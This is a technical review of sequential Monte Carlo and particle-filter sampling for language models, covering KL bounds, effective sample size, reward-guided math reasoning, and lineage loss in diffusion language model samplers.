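Zhao and colleagues computed both bounds for the yes/no toxicity target with increasing numbers of texts. With the base model as proposal, plain importance sampling generally produced no toxic stories, so its lower bound stayed far too low. Adding resampling guided by the learned twists brought the two bounds together, but only with a large number of texts.

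The twist-induced proposal achieved the same result with orders of magnitude fewer texts. With this proposal, resampling made no visible difference, presumably because the proposal already used all the information in the learned twists. Where resampling helped, doing so only when ESS was low gave results similar to doing so at every step.

The agreement between the bounds is good evidence of coverage, since the exact stories came from rejection sampling and not from the twists. The evidence is weaker for small regions, because each point averages only 20 runs, each with its own randomly selected exact story. Twenty exact stories miss a region with a tenth of the target's probability 12% of the time, and a region with a hundredth of it 82% of the time.

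### Reverse and forward KL on three tasks

With a good estimate of log Z, both divergences follow from averages of known quantities:

reverse KL = average over q of log(q(y) / (p0(y)φ(y))) + log Z,

forward KL = average over σ of log(p0(y)φ(y) / q(y)) − log Z.

An error in log Z raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount for every sampler, so it does not affect the rankings.

The three tasks differ in their targets and in where the exact samples come from.

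- In the toxicity task, TinyStories writes 20 tokens and the potential is the classifier's probability that the story is toxic. Zhao and colleagues collected 2,000 exact stories by rejection, which took several hours.
- In the review task, GPT2-Medium continues "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the potential is the probability that a classifier assigns to a one-star rating. Rejection took less than an hour.
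- In the infilling task, TinyStories writes 15 tokens that have to fit before a given ten-token continuation. To get an exact sample, one lets the model write 25 tokens and treats the last ten as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact draw from the target for that continuation.

The table compares four training methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises reverse KL. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains the proposal to minimise forward KL. SIXO learns twists by training a classifier to separate target texts from base-model texts.

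| Method | Toxicity, reverse | Toxicity, forward | Reviews, reverse | Reviews, forward | Infilling, reverse | Infilling, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |

On toxicity, PPO has the lowest reverse KL and contrastive twists have the lowest forward KL. These two methods rank the same way relative to each other on infilling, and on both tasks the differences are larger than the reported uncertainty. On reviews, contrastive twists have the lowest KL in both directions. Two other ways of learning twists did worse than the contrastive method on every measure.

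The toxicity result is the cleaner comparison because all the methods learned from approximate samples. On infilling, PPO trained only on its own samples while the others also used exact target samples, so PPO's high forward KL may be partly due to its training data.

Training on exact samples improved results on toxic stories. In a separate toxicity test with fewer samples, DPG reached a forward KL of 1.50 when trained on exact stories and 2.48 when trained on the same number of weighted draws. For contrastive twists, the figures were 2.68 and 3.22. On reviews, where target texts are easier to find, exact samples gave DPG only a small advantage, and contrastive twists did slightly better with weighted draws.

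### How large a region these numbers allow a sampler to lose

It is tempting to conclude that PPO dropped some kinds of toxic story, but the averages don't establish this. Suppose that a region holds a share m of the target and receives a share δ of the sampler's draws. Then

forward KL ≥ m log(m/δ) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − δ)).

PPO's forward KL of 1.32 therefore means that any region holding half of the target's probability must receive at least 1.8% of PPO's draws. But a region holding a tenth could receive as few as one draw in 14 million. Even for contrastive twists, with a forward KL of 1.07, a region that size could receive as few as about one draw in a million.

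A slight misfit everywhere could also produce the 1.32 without any lost region, since it amounts to only 0.066 per token over 20 tokens. The individual values of log(σ/q) on the 2,000 exact stories could distinguish the two explanations. If the 1.32 came from PPO nearly losing a tenth of the target, about 200 of those stories would have values averaging around 14.

The forward KL also sets an upper limit on population ESS (see the first section). The limit is 27% for PPO on toxicity and 34% for contrastive twists. It is 0.014% for an infilling problem with a forward KL of 8.87, so plain importance sampling from that problem's proposal would need many thousands of draws to match one exact sample.

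### Strongly tilted targets

These checks depend on exact samples, which become scarce as the tilt grows. Rejection sampling requires a known maximum for the potential, and a learned reward model may not have a useful one. If the assumed maximum is 1,000 times too high, rejection takes 1,000 times as many draws as necessary. The infilling construction needs no maximum, but it applies only when the model can generate the condition itself, and the user cannot choose the continuation.

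Zhao and colleagues also tilted the toxicity target more strongly by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power. With the log-probability of toxicity as the reward, this is a temperature of β = 0.1. They state that no exact samples are available for this target and give one example story instead of a divergence.

Rejection sampling still works with the tenth power of the probability, because that power cannot exceed 1. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used it with the same base model and prompt. It accepted 0.06% of stories, compared with 0.99% for the untransformed probability. At the 0.06% rate, 2,000 exact samples take about 3.3 million draws.

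Their figures also give the population ESS of the base model as a proposal, which is Z divided by the average potential under the target. This ESS is 2.6% for the untransformed probability and between 0.06% and 0.15% for the tenth power, where 1,000 base-model stories are equivalent to about one exact draw.

Kim and colleagues try to make the strongly tilted target easier to reach by moving the base model toward it in stages.

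1. Train a twist function on the current model with contrastive twist learning.
2. Draw stories with sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Train a new twist function on the fine-tuned model, with weights corrected so that the target stays the same, and repeat from step 2.

The stories became more toxic with each round, approaching the toxicity of exact target samples. The forward KL of the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two.

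The improvement looks less impressive next to the original base model, whose forward KL to the target is lower than that of any trained proposal. This KL is the average log potential under the target minus log Z. The acceptance rate of 0.06% makes −log Z about 7.4, and the average toxicity of 0.91 among exact samples makes the average log potential −0.9 or lower, so the base model's KL is at most about 6.6. By this measure, training made the sampler much better at writing toxic stories but did not improve its coverage of the target. The comparison assumes that both sets of figures describe stories of the same length and that the log Z estimate used to compute the reported KLs is accurate. If that estimate were too low by one, each reported KL would be too high by one.

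### Measurements without exact samples

When exact samples are unavailable, one can still compare samplers by estimating the quantity log Z minus the reverse KL. Since log Z is the same for every sampler on a given problem, a higher estimate means a lower reverse KL. The estimates are not comparable between problems, because each problem has its own Z. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) compares samplers this way on four tasks, including writing Python code and database queries.

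On one representative problem per task, with ten particles, importance weighting improved the estimate in all four tasks, and resampling improved it further in two. These results are weak evidence about coverage, because missing a tenth of the target's probability mass can add as little as 0.1 to the reverse KL. If all the samplers missed the same tenth, the comparison would not change.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) considers evaluating sequential Monte Carlo with the bounds of Zhao and colleagues. But even in the paper's relatively simple setting, there are too few particles for the output distribution to come close to the target, so the paper uses a weaker measure based on log-probabilities.

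### A billion labelled responses

In November 2026, Xun, Johnson and colleagues published *PosteriorBench*, a much larger test with exact samples. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for seven behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect, such as profanity or a Chinese character. This gave 21 yes/no targets, with base-model probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

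For each target they set aside 250 exact responses for scoring. The chance that all 250 miss a region with 2% of the target's probability is less than 1%, by the (1 − m)^h formula. The forward KL compares these responses with the sampler's successful outputs, and each response can contribute at most 50 to it.

No method got close to the target with few model calls. Methods without training, such as choosing a system prompt that elicits the behaviour, stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. Ordinary fine-tuning on exact samples matched them after about a million calls and kept improving. Contrastive twists, DPG and the other published training methods were no more efficient than this fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues had found contrastive twists preferable when exact samples were scarce, but their classifier gave partial scores to nearly toxic stories, whereas Xun and colleagues gave each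 method only a yes or no for each response.

In one example, a sampler that often produces the desired behaviour is still far from the target distribution. The task was to answer "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" with profanity, which the base model does about once in 18,000 responses, so its forward KL to the target is 9.8. Among successful responses, the forward KL was 3.1 for a fine-tuned model but 25.1 for the best system prompt. The prompt made profanity common, but this KL limits the prompted sampler's population ESS to about one part in 80 billion, compared with one part in 18,000 for the base model. The prompted sampler was therefore a far worse proposal for importance sampling than the base model without a prompt.

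Mixing up to 16 system prompts, instead of using only the best one, lowered the average forward KL across tasks and left the reverse KL about the same, as one would expect if different prompts reach different parts of the target. Xun and colleagues chose prompts using a score that, like Loula and colleagues' score, estimates log Z minus the reverse KL, so it increases little when coverage improves in this way.

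A sampler can have a high forward KL without missing whole kinds of response. As a control, Xun and colleagues tested a sampler that repeats stored exact samples at random. It received the worst possible forward score of 50, because none of the 250 reference responses appeared in its store word for word. Yet a few hundred stored responses would include nearly every common way of showing the behaviour. Forward KL is sensitive to exact wording in long texts, so someone who cares about kinds of answer has to group the texts first.

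Longer responses make this worse, since KL adds up over tokens. When Xun and colleagues allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language model to judge two behaviours that were more complicated, every method did worse than on the main benchmark. Fine-tuning on exact samples was not yet effective within the budget they set.

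## Mathematical reasoning with particle filters that adjust themselves by effective sample size

On mathematics problems, researchers usually judge a sampler by how often it finds the right answer and seldom compare its output with exact samples from the target distribution. Some of these samplers use ESS both to decide when to resample and to set how strongly the rewards count.

### How a process reward model guides the search

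The target is the base model's distribution over solutions, given that the final answer is correct. The ideal score for a partial solution is therefore V, the probability that the base model would finish it correctly. To train a process reward model to estimate V, developers typically have a model finish the same partial solution many times and use the share of correct endings as the label (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026). If six of eight endings are correct, the label is 0.75.

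*Rollout Roulette* (2025) uses such a model to guide a particle filter, another name for sequential Monte Carlo. After each step of reasoning, the filter resamples the unfinished solutions in proportion to their scores. With only four particles, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was more accurate than GPT-4o, a much larger model.

### Overconfident early scores

The first steps of a solution often reveal little about whether it will succeed, so early scores should be similar and cautious. But *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) both report that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success.

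In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score partial solutions of 1,000 tokens on 128 problems from MATH500, and estimated each one's true chance of success by sampling. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker reward model overestimated even more.

Overestimating every draft by the same factor leaves ESS unchanged. If four drafts each have a 30% chance of success and all score 0.9, their weights are equal and ESS is 4. ESS falls too far when scores differ more than the evidence justifies. If one draft scores 0.9 and the other three score 0.12, the first has 71% of the weight and ESS is about 1.9. Picking the best of several finished solutions depends only on how the scores rank them, but a particle filter also depends on the relative sizes of the scores.

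On the AIME 2025 competition problems, Giannone and colleagues found that success was strongly correlated with ESS as a share of the particle count. Problem difficulty could explain part of this correlation. On an easy problem, most drafts go well and get similar scores, so ESS and accuracy would both be high even if neither affected the other. An experiment that changes ESS is better evidence of whether it affects accuracy.

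### Raising the temperature when ESS falls

Giannone and colleagues ran that experiment with a method they call entropic annealing. Let r be the logarithm of a particle's score, t the current step and T the maximum number of steps. When ESS falls below half the particle count, the filter replaces the weights exp(r) with exp(r/τ), where

τ = max(1, (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T)).

The resampling temperature τ is separate from the target's temperature β. A higher τ makes the weights more even, so more drafts survive. The rule applies only in the first half of the steps, and its effect fades as t grows.

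An optional look-ahead generates one further step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the text. Look-ahead was active in only about 10–12% of steps. On AIME 2024 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight particles with look-ahead did about as well as 32 without it.

### Where annealing helped

The main experiments used Qwen models with 2 to 32 particles and up to 300 steps per solution. They all used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, including to select the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first four rows use random subsets of 128 problems, and the AIME rows average over five particle counts and five runs.

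| Benchmark | 1.5B model, standard filter | 1.5B model, annealed | 7B model, standard filter | 7B model, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.75 | 93.75 | 96.20 | 95.80 |
| MATH500 | 60.15 | 66.42 | 70.31 | 71.09 |
| DeepMath | 22.65 | 25.00 | 34.37 | 35.93 |
| OmniMath | 8.59 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.93 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 19.8 | 25.1 |

On MATH500, the smaller model solved eight more of the 128 problems and the larger model solved one more. Averages over three runs were nearly the same. There was no gain on GSM8K, where the standard filter already solved almost every problem, or on AIME 2024 with the 7B model. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 26.6% to 38.9% on AIME 2025 when solutions could be 12,000 tokens long, but fell from 20.0% to 18.9% with a limit of 4,000.

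The runs with two particles give a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. Two weights always have an ESS of at least 1, which is half the particle count, so the rule can hardly ever take effect. Yet the two filters' scores differed by up to five percentage points on AIME, with each sometimes ahead. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth about three points.

The published procedure also gives the annealed filter a less random resampling method, so the temperature rule may not account for the whole gain. With 32 particles on AIME 2024, the 1.5B model took 37% longer with the annealed filter than with the standard one, or 53% longer with look-ahead.

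Even so, the evidence favours the basic idea, since results improved in most of the comparisons and annealing also helped with the weaker reward model. A low ESS early in a solution is a useful warning that most of the filter's computation is about to go to a few candidates with uncertain scores, and keeping ESS higher can lead to more correct answers.

### What ESS measures after the weights are flattened

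If four drafts have rewards 2, 0, 0 and 0, their weights exp(r) are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, and the ESS is 1.87. This is less than half the number of drafts, so at step 19 of 300 the rule sets τ to 2. The weights become exp(r/2), or 2.72, 1, 1 and 1, and the ESS rises to 3.15.

Flattening the weights leaves the four texts and their rewards unchanged, but it can change how many copies of each draft the filter makes. The filter uses systematic resampling, which rounds each particle's expected number of copies up or down. The first draft would get two or three of the four places with the original weights, but only one or two with the flattened ones. If its high score was a mistake, the extra places for the other drafts could keep a correct solution from being lost.

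But the higher ESS doesn't mean the drafts fit the original target better, because ESS mostly reflects the rule that flattens the weights to keep it high. With an infinite τ, for example, ESS would be 4 and the filter would sample from the base model.

If a sampler divides each new score by the old one, as in the first section, the intermediate scores cancel, so flattening them does not change the final target. The published procedure of Giannone and colleagues multiplies the scores without dividing, so its target is the base model's probability times the product of all the step scores. Even with a perfect reward model, a correct solution that scored 0.9 at each of ten steps would count 357 times as much as one that scored 0.5 at each. Flattening the scores at one step permanently changes this product by an amount that depends on the other particles in the run, so ESS no longer refers to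 a fixed target.

The filter could keep both the benefit and the target by resampling in proportion to exp(r/2) and giving each copy the remaining factor, exp(r/2), as its weight. With two copies of the first draft and two other drafts, the remaining weights would be 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, with an ESS of 3.30. This ESS would still refer to the original target, but it would count the two copies as separate texts.

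### Solving a problem with one good particle

None of this may matter to someone who only wants the answer. If each of 32 finished solutions had an independent 10% chance of being correct, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was correct, and a reliable final check could identify it.

The accuracy figures above don't measure how well a filter represents the target. Suppose half of the base model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. A filter that always returns the same algebraic solution misses at least half of the target, yet its accuracy is 100%, the same as that of a filter that returns both kinds in the right proportions.

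Giannone and colleagues found that the annealed filter's responses were more diverse than the standard filter's. They shared fewer words and were less similar in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. Their lengths fell into two clusters, while the standard filter produced mostly short answers. This suggests that annealing keeps some approaches that the standard filter would drop. However, the tests compare responses with one another and not with the target distribution, so they can't show whether the approaches appear in the right proportions or whether some are still missing.

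### How many particles a guarantee requires

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* asks how many particles it takes to sample accurately from the target. Its filter does divide each new score by the old one. The main theorem has two conditions:

- No single step raises the true V by more than a factor C.
- At every step, the χ² divergence between the true target for partial solutions and the one implied by the reward model's scores is at most D.

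With H steps and N particles, the theorem then guarantees

sampling error ≤ H √(C(1 + D)/N),

where the error is the largest difference in the probability of any event. For ten steps, C = 2 and a perfect reward model, an error of at most 0.1 takes 20,000 particles. With 32 particles the bound is 2.5, which is no guarantee at all because the error can never exceed 1.

The first condition excludes sudden, rare improvements. In the type A example, choosing a type A answer raises V by a factor of 5,000, so even a one-step problem would need 500,000 particles for an error of 0.1. ESS can't be used to check this condition, because the condition also covers steps that no particle took.

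The second condition concerns errors in the scores. With ψ for the reward model's score, the divergence is

χ² = (average of ψ/V) × (average of V/ψ) − 1,

where both averages are over the target. Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing, so uniform overconfidence is harmless here too. If the scores are accurate on half of the target but 100 times too low on the other half, χ² is 24.5. A reward model that dismisses an unusual but correct approach is therefore a much greater danger than one that is too generous to every draft.

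A second version of the theorem allows for a few extreme errors by adding a term to the bound: the share of the target on which the scores are too low by more than a chosen factor. For a fixed factor, this term doesn't shrink as N grows.

Both versions of the guarantee describe a single text drawn from each run, averaged over many runs. The particles within a run could all be near-copies of one another without violating it, so a filter that satisfies the guarantee may still represent the target poorly in any one run.

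### Limits that remain with good scores

Even with a perfect reward model, the number of particles the standard filter needs grows at least in proportion to √H. In the extreme case of one particle, resampling always returns the same particle, so the scores have no effect and the filter samples from the base model.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* avoids this by accepting or rejecting each proposed step on its own, with a probability proportional to the ratio of the new score to the old one. If the scores are perfect, this samples the target exactly, even with one particle. Otherwise, the error bound is the sum of √χ² over the steps, divided by √N, so the bound shrinks as the reward model improves.

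Imperfect scores further limit any filter that chooses its particles without using scores from later steps. Even if each score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, the number of particles needed to cover the target must keep growing with the length of the solution. The proven minimum grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 1.3 particles at a million steps, so it matters little in practice. Using later scores might avoid this limit, but how much it would help is an open question.

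### Whether sampling error predicts accuracy

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* tested the theory on a task with exact target samples. The base distribution was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering one prompt, and the target was the same model answering another. This made it possible to calculate V exactly and to add controlled errors to the scores. In two sets of 50 tasks with 32 particles, the sampling error rose with the distance between the two prompts' distributions and with the errors in the scores. The conditions therefore seem to identify what makes sampling hard, but the bound is too pessimistic, since the filter made good use of scores whose χ² was far larger than the number of particles.

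The filter was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, with 100 trials per problem. When the researchers varied how extreme the reward model's scores were on ten of these problems, a larger χ² often went with higher accuracy. Their explanation is that extreme scores remove more wrong drafts but may also remove some kinds of correct solution. This makes the sample less faithful to the target but raises the share of correct answers.

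This result seems to conflict with the success of annealing, which makes the scores less extreme. One possible reason is that the two studies chose answers differently. The χ² experiment measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle, so a filter did better if it removed wrong drafts. Giannone and colleagues returned the particle with the highest score, so keeping more alternatives did less harm and left more candidates to choose from. The two studies also changed the scores at different times, since annealing acts only early and only when ESS is low.

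### Confidence in place of a reward model

A later method, described in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), uses no reward model. It gives more weight to drafts in which the language model was more certain of its recent tokens, as measured by their entropy. On the hardest quarter of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the method with 16 particles raised the share of correct solutions by an average of 6.1 percentage points over independent sampling.

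ESS is even less informative about the target here, because the filter subtracts the mean entropy from each particle's entropy and divides by the standard deviation before computing weights. Suppose four drafts have entropies of 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.31. With the usual sample standard deviation, the first draft's log-weight is exactly 2 above the others, so ESS is 1.87, as in the example above. Entropies of 0.3, 3, 3 and 3 would give the same ESS, because the rescaling removes the size of the gap.

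The paper calls its weights heuristic and does not claim that the filter samples from the distribution of correct solutions. A related version that also gives the model a hint illustrates the gap between accuracy and coverage. On one AIME problem, independent sampling found one correct solution in 32 samples, and the hinted version found two in eight particles. Matching lengths and entropy statistics suggest that the eight particles contained only three distinct texts and that the two correct solutions were copies of each other.

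### Revising copies after resampling

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues try to repair this loss of variety by revising low-reward copies after resampling. Their sampler proposes a new final block of text for each copy and accepts or rejects it by a Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to change samples without changing their distribution.

These moves don't guarantee coverage. They rewrite only the last 64 or 512 tokens, so if every surviving draft opened with algebra before that point, they can't restore a geometric opening. They also have a slightly different target from the one that guides the particles.

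Restricting the moves to low-reward copies causes a further distortion. Suppose the target is split equally between low-reward and high-reward texts, and the particles already match it. If each low-reward particle moves to a fresh draw from the target, half of them become high-reward. High-reward particles don't move, so the high-reward share rises from 50% to 75%. This probably helps accuracy, which is all the experiments measured. ESS stays at its maximum because the moves leave the weights equal.

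## Diffusion language models that lose lineages while effective sample size stays high

Resampling can raise ESS while reducing variety, as the first section showed. Some experiments with diffusion language models track both the weights and the surviving lineages, so they show how far ESS and variety can diverge.

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholders, called masks, and replaces several at each step. In the experiments below, an answer usually has 256 positions, split into eight blocks of 32. The model fills one block at a time, repeating three steps until the block is full.

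1. For every masked position in the block, it predicts a distribution over tokens and draws one token.
2. It keeps the drawn tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. If there are none, it keeps the most probable one.
3. It leaves the other positions masked and predicts them again, taking the kept tokens into account.

The model never changes a kept token.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs several of these drafts as particles. Each particle's weight is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it kept, so the model's own confidence replaces a reward model. At the end of each block, the sampler resamples if ESS is below half the particle count. The target is the model's distribution over ways of filling in the text, tilted with the total log-probability of the kept tokens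 as the reward and β = 1.

With four particles, the method raised average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks from 49.3% to 52.1% for the model LLaDA-1.5, and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream-7B. For LLaDA-1.5, the final ESS was between 2.65 and 3.52, depending on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that no single particle dominated and that the particles were still reasonably diverse.

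### What the final ESS leaves out

The final ESS shows that no single particle dominated the weights, but it is a poor measure of diversity because it reflects only the weights accumulated since the last resampling. Suppose that resampling turned all four particles into copies of one draft with equal weights, giving an ESS of 4. If their weights drifted to 4, 2, 2 and 1 as they finished, the final ESS would be 3.24, the same as for four unrelated drafts with those weights.

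Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, ran the same method with 16 particles and labelled each particle with its founding ancestor. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, an average of 5.21 of the 16 lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.06 with Dream-7B.

Dream's 16 finished particles contained an average of 1.23 distinct texts. At least one particle was correct on 78.5% of the problems, only slightly more than the 76.2% that Luo and colleagues report for a single ordinary draft. These counts don't apply directly to runs with four particles, but they show that the method can lose almost all the variety among its particles.

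### How many lineages survive one resampling

The self-rewarding sampler uses multinomial resampling, which chooses the parent of each new particle independently, with probability proportional to weight. Suppose a lineage holds a share v of the total weight. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − v, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. Adding up the survival probabilities gives

expected surviving lineages = Σ [1 − (1 − v)^N], summed over the lineages.

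If there are N lineages of one particle each, all with equal weights, then v = 1/N and the sum is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N).

With 16 particles, an average of 10.3 lineages survive, so resampling deletes more than a third of them. For large N, about 63% survive. ESS is 16 both before and after resampling because the particles have equal weights each time.

The expected number of surviving lineages is highest when the weights are equal. A lineage's survival probability rises more and more slowly as its weight v grows, so shifting weight from a light lineage to a heavier one always lowers that number. In practice, the weights are far from equal at resampling, because the sampler resamples only when ESS is below 8. On GSM8K, an average of 9.1 of the 16 particles left no copies at each resampling with LLaDA, and 11.7 with Dream.

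The ESS just before resampling does contain information about this loss. If the weights add up to one, two new particles have the same parent with probability Σ wᵢ², which equals 1/ESS. This probability is one in eight when ESS is 8 and two in three when it is 1.5. Logging ESS before every resampling would therefore be much more informative than recording a single final value.

### Why the start of the text suffers most

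A deleted lineage never returns, so the losses add up. If a sampler resampled 16 equally weighted particles at each of the seven boundaries between eight blocks, ESS would stay at 16 while the expected number of surviving lineages fell to 10.3 after the first boundary, 7.7 after the second, 6.3 after the third, and about 3.7 after the seventh.

Losing lineages reduces diversity most at the start of the text. Each particle generates its own last block, so the last blocks can all differ, but the first blocks come only from the founders whose lineages survive. On the MATH-500 benchmark, LLaDA's 16 finished particles contained an average of 6.9 distinct texts but only 2.7 lineages, so they had at most 2.7 different first blocks on average.

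Statisticians know this problem from particle filters outside language modelling. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) describes how the number of distinct ancestors falls rapidly as runs get longer. *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026) gives an example with 100 paths, most of which share the same ancestors early in the run.

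Adding particles only postpones the collapse. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove that with N particles, the expected number of steps back to a common ancestor is at most a constant times N log N, however long the run. Their proof assumes multinomial resampling at every step and weights that stay within a fixed range. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) shows that for a fixed number of final particles, the number of steps back to a common ancestor grows in proportion to N. Doubling N therefore roughly doubles the length of the final stretch in which these particles differ, but if the text is long enough, they still all share the same opening.

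With equal weights, 16 particles would need about 30 rounds of resampling before they all descended from one ancestor. Dream's particles usually shared one ancestor within the eight blocks of a single answer, so their weights must have been very uneven.

### Three ways to resample

Systematic resampling loses fewer lineages than multinomial resampling. It lays the particles end to end along a line, each with a length proportional to its weight, and marks N evenly spaced points from a random start. It then copies each particle once for every point that falls on it. This keeps every particle when the weights are equal, but still deletes many of the light ones when the weights are uneven. For example, a particle whose expected number of copies is 0.4 is deleted 60% of the time.

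Systematic resampling, which uses evenly spaced points, doesn't always improve on multinomial resampling. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) gives a counterexample, though it proves that residual and stratified resampling do improve on multinomial resampling.

Chopthin, from *The chopthin algorithm for resampling* (Gandy and Lau, 2015), limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to a chosen number η, but doesn't make the weights equal. It calculates a threshold a that gives the right total number of particles, then treats each particle according to its weight w.

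- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and a survivor gets weight a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle normally stays as it is.
- If w is higher, Chopthin splits the particle into about 2w/(ηa) copies, which share its weight.

On average, the total weight of a particle's copies equals its original weight, so the target stays the same. Ahmadi and colleagues set η to 3 + √8 (about 5.83), which guarantees an ESS of at least N/2 after resampling.

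The table shows the three methods applied to the weights 16, 2, 1 and 1 from the first section, with each particle as its own lineage.

| Method | Expected surviving lineages | ESS after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 1.7 | 4 |
| Systematic | 1.8 | 4 |
| Chopthin | 2.7 | 3.1 or 3.7 |

Chopthin keeps the most lineages but has the lowest ESS, so choosing a resampling method by its ESS would favour the other two, which lose more lineages.

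### A floor under the weights

Chopthin can't save a particle whose weight is already negligible, and weights that are products of many probabilities quickly become very uneven. If each token has a probability of 0.95 in one draft and 0.85 in another, the first draft has about 35 times the weight of the second after one block of 32 tokens.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore raise any weight below 1/N of the largest weight to that level before checking ESS. With 16 particles, the second draft would have 1/16 of the first draft's weight instead of 1/35.

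Unlike Chopthin, the floor changes the target, much as flattening the weights did in the previous section. At a single block boundary, the particles whose weights were raised to the floor can hold at most 48% of the total weight, when they make up 15 of the 16. For LLaDA on GSM8K they held 5.7% on average, so the change at a typical boundary was small.

Small changes can still build up, because the sampler carries the raised weights into the next block. Suppose a draft gets 1/160 of the leader's weight in each of three blocks, without resampling in between. Its final weight should be about one four-millionth of the leader's, but the floor keeps it at 1/16. The average for one boundary doesn't bound this cumulative error.

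### More lineages and more correct drafts

Each table cell lists the result for the original sampler first, then for the version that uses Chopthin and the floor. A separate reward model selected the final answers used to calculate accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Lineages (of 16) | Distinct texts | Problems with a correct particle (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 2.71 → 6.98 | 6.90 → 10.53 | 54.2 → 63.6 | 49.0 → 52.4 |
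| LLaDA, GSM8K | 5.21 → 10.04 | 7.80 → 11.28 | 90.8 → 94.2 | 88.2 → 90.5 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 2.96 → 7.79 | 2.45 → 5.96 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 48.2 → 56.1 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 10.36 → 13.45 | 5.88 → 8.37 | 55.6 → 58.7 | 49.8 → 50.6 |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 1.55 → 5.37 | 3.47 → 7.70 | 44.2 → 58.8 | 41.8 → 46.8 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 1.06 → 4.36 | 1.23 → 5.43 | 78.5 → 89.9 | 78.2 → 86.7 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 1.33 → 4.65 | 3.11 → 8.11 | 49.4 → 75.0 | 48.8 → 67.1 |
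| Dream, MBPP | 1.88 → 5.90 | 4.96 → 9.62 | 62.2 → 70.8 | 59.8 → 62.0 |

All four measures improved in every row. The gains were largest for Dream, which had lost the most lineages. The floor seems to account for most of Dream's gains. On GSM8K, Chopthin alone raised Dream's lineages only from 1.06 to 1.10, and the share of problems with a correct particle fell slightly, to 77.3%.

One explanation for the gains is that an unfinished draft's weight poorly predicts whether the draft will be correct. Luo and colleagues found that in 24% to 31% of blocks, the particle with the highest weight at the start did not have the highest weight at the end.

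Ahmadi and colleagues also used the weights from the new sampler to calculate how likely multinomial resampling would have been to delete the lineages that led to correct answers. On 96% of the GSM8K problems for which Dream produced a correct answer, at least one of these lineages had at some point faced a more than 50% chance of deletion. This figure overstates the risk somewhat, because it includes problems where other correct lineages were safe.

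### Where accuracy fell

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested four settings in which a process reward model supplied the weights. With Dream on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 48.2%, although the share of problems with at least one correct particle rose by three percentage points. The new version solved 23 problems that the old one missed but failed on 28 that the old one solved, so chance could easily explain the drop.

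How the final answer was chosen made a much larger difference. When the sampler returned the particle in which the model was most confident, as Luo and colleagues' sampler does, Chopthin with the floor lowered accuracy in nine of the twelve settings. For Dream on GSM8K with the model's own confidence as the weight, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.6%, even though many more problems had a correct particle.

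Ahmadi and colleagues explain that this rule undervalues the low-confidence lineages that the floor is meant to keep. That accounts for the unused correct drafts, but not for the fall. The fall may occur because a more varied population also includes more wrong drafts in which the model is very confident.

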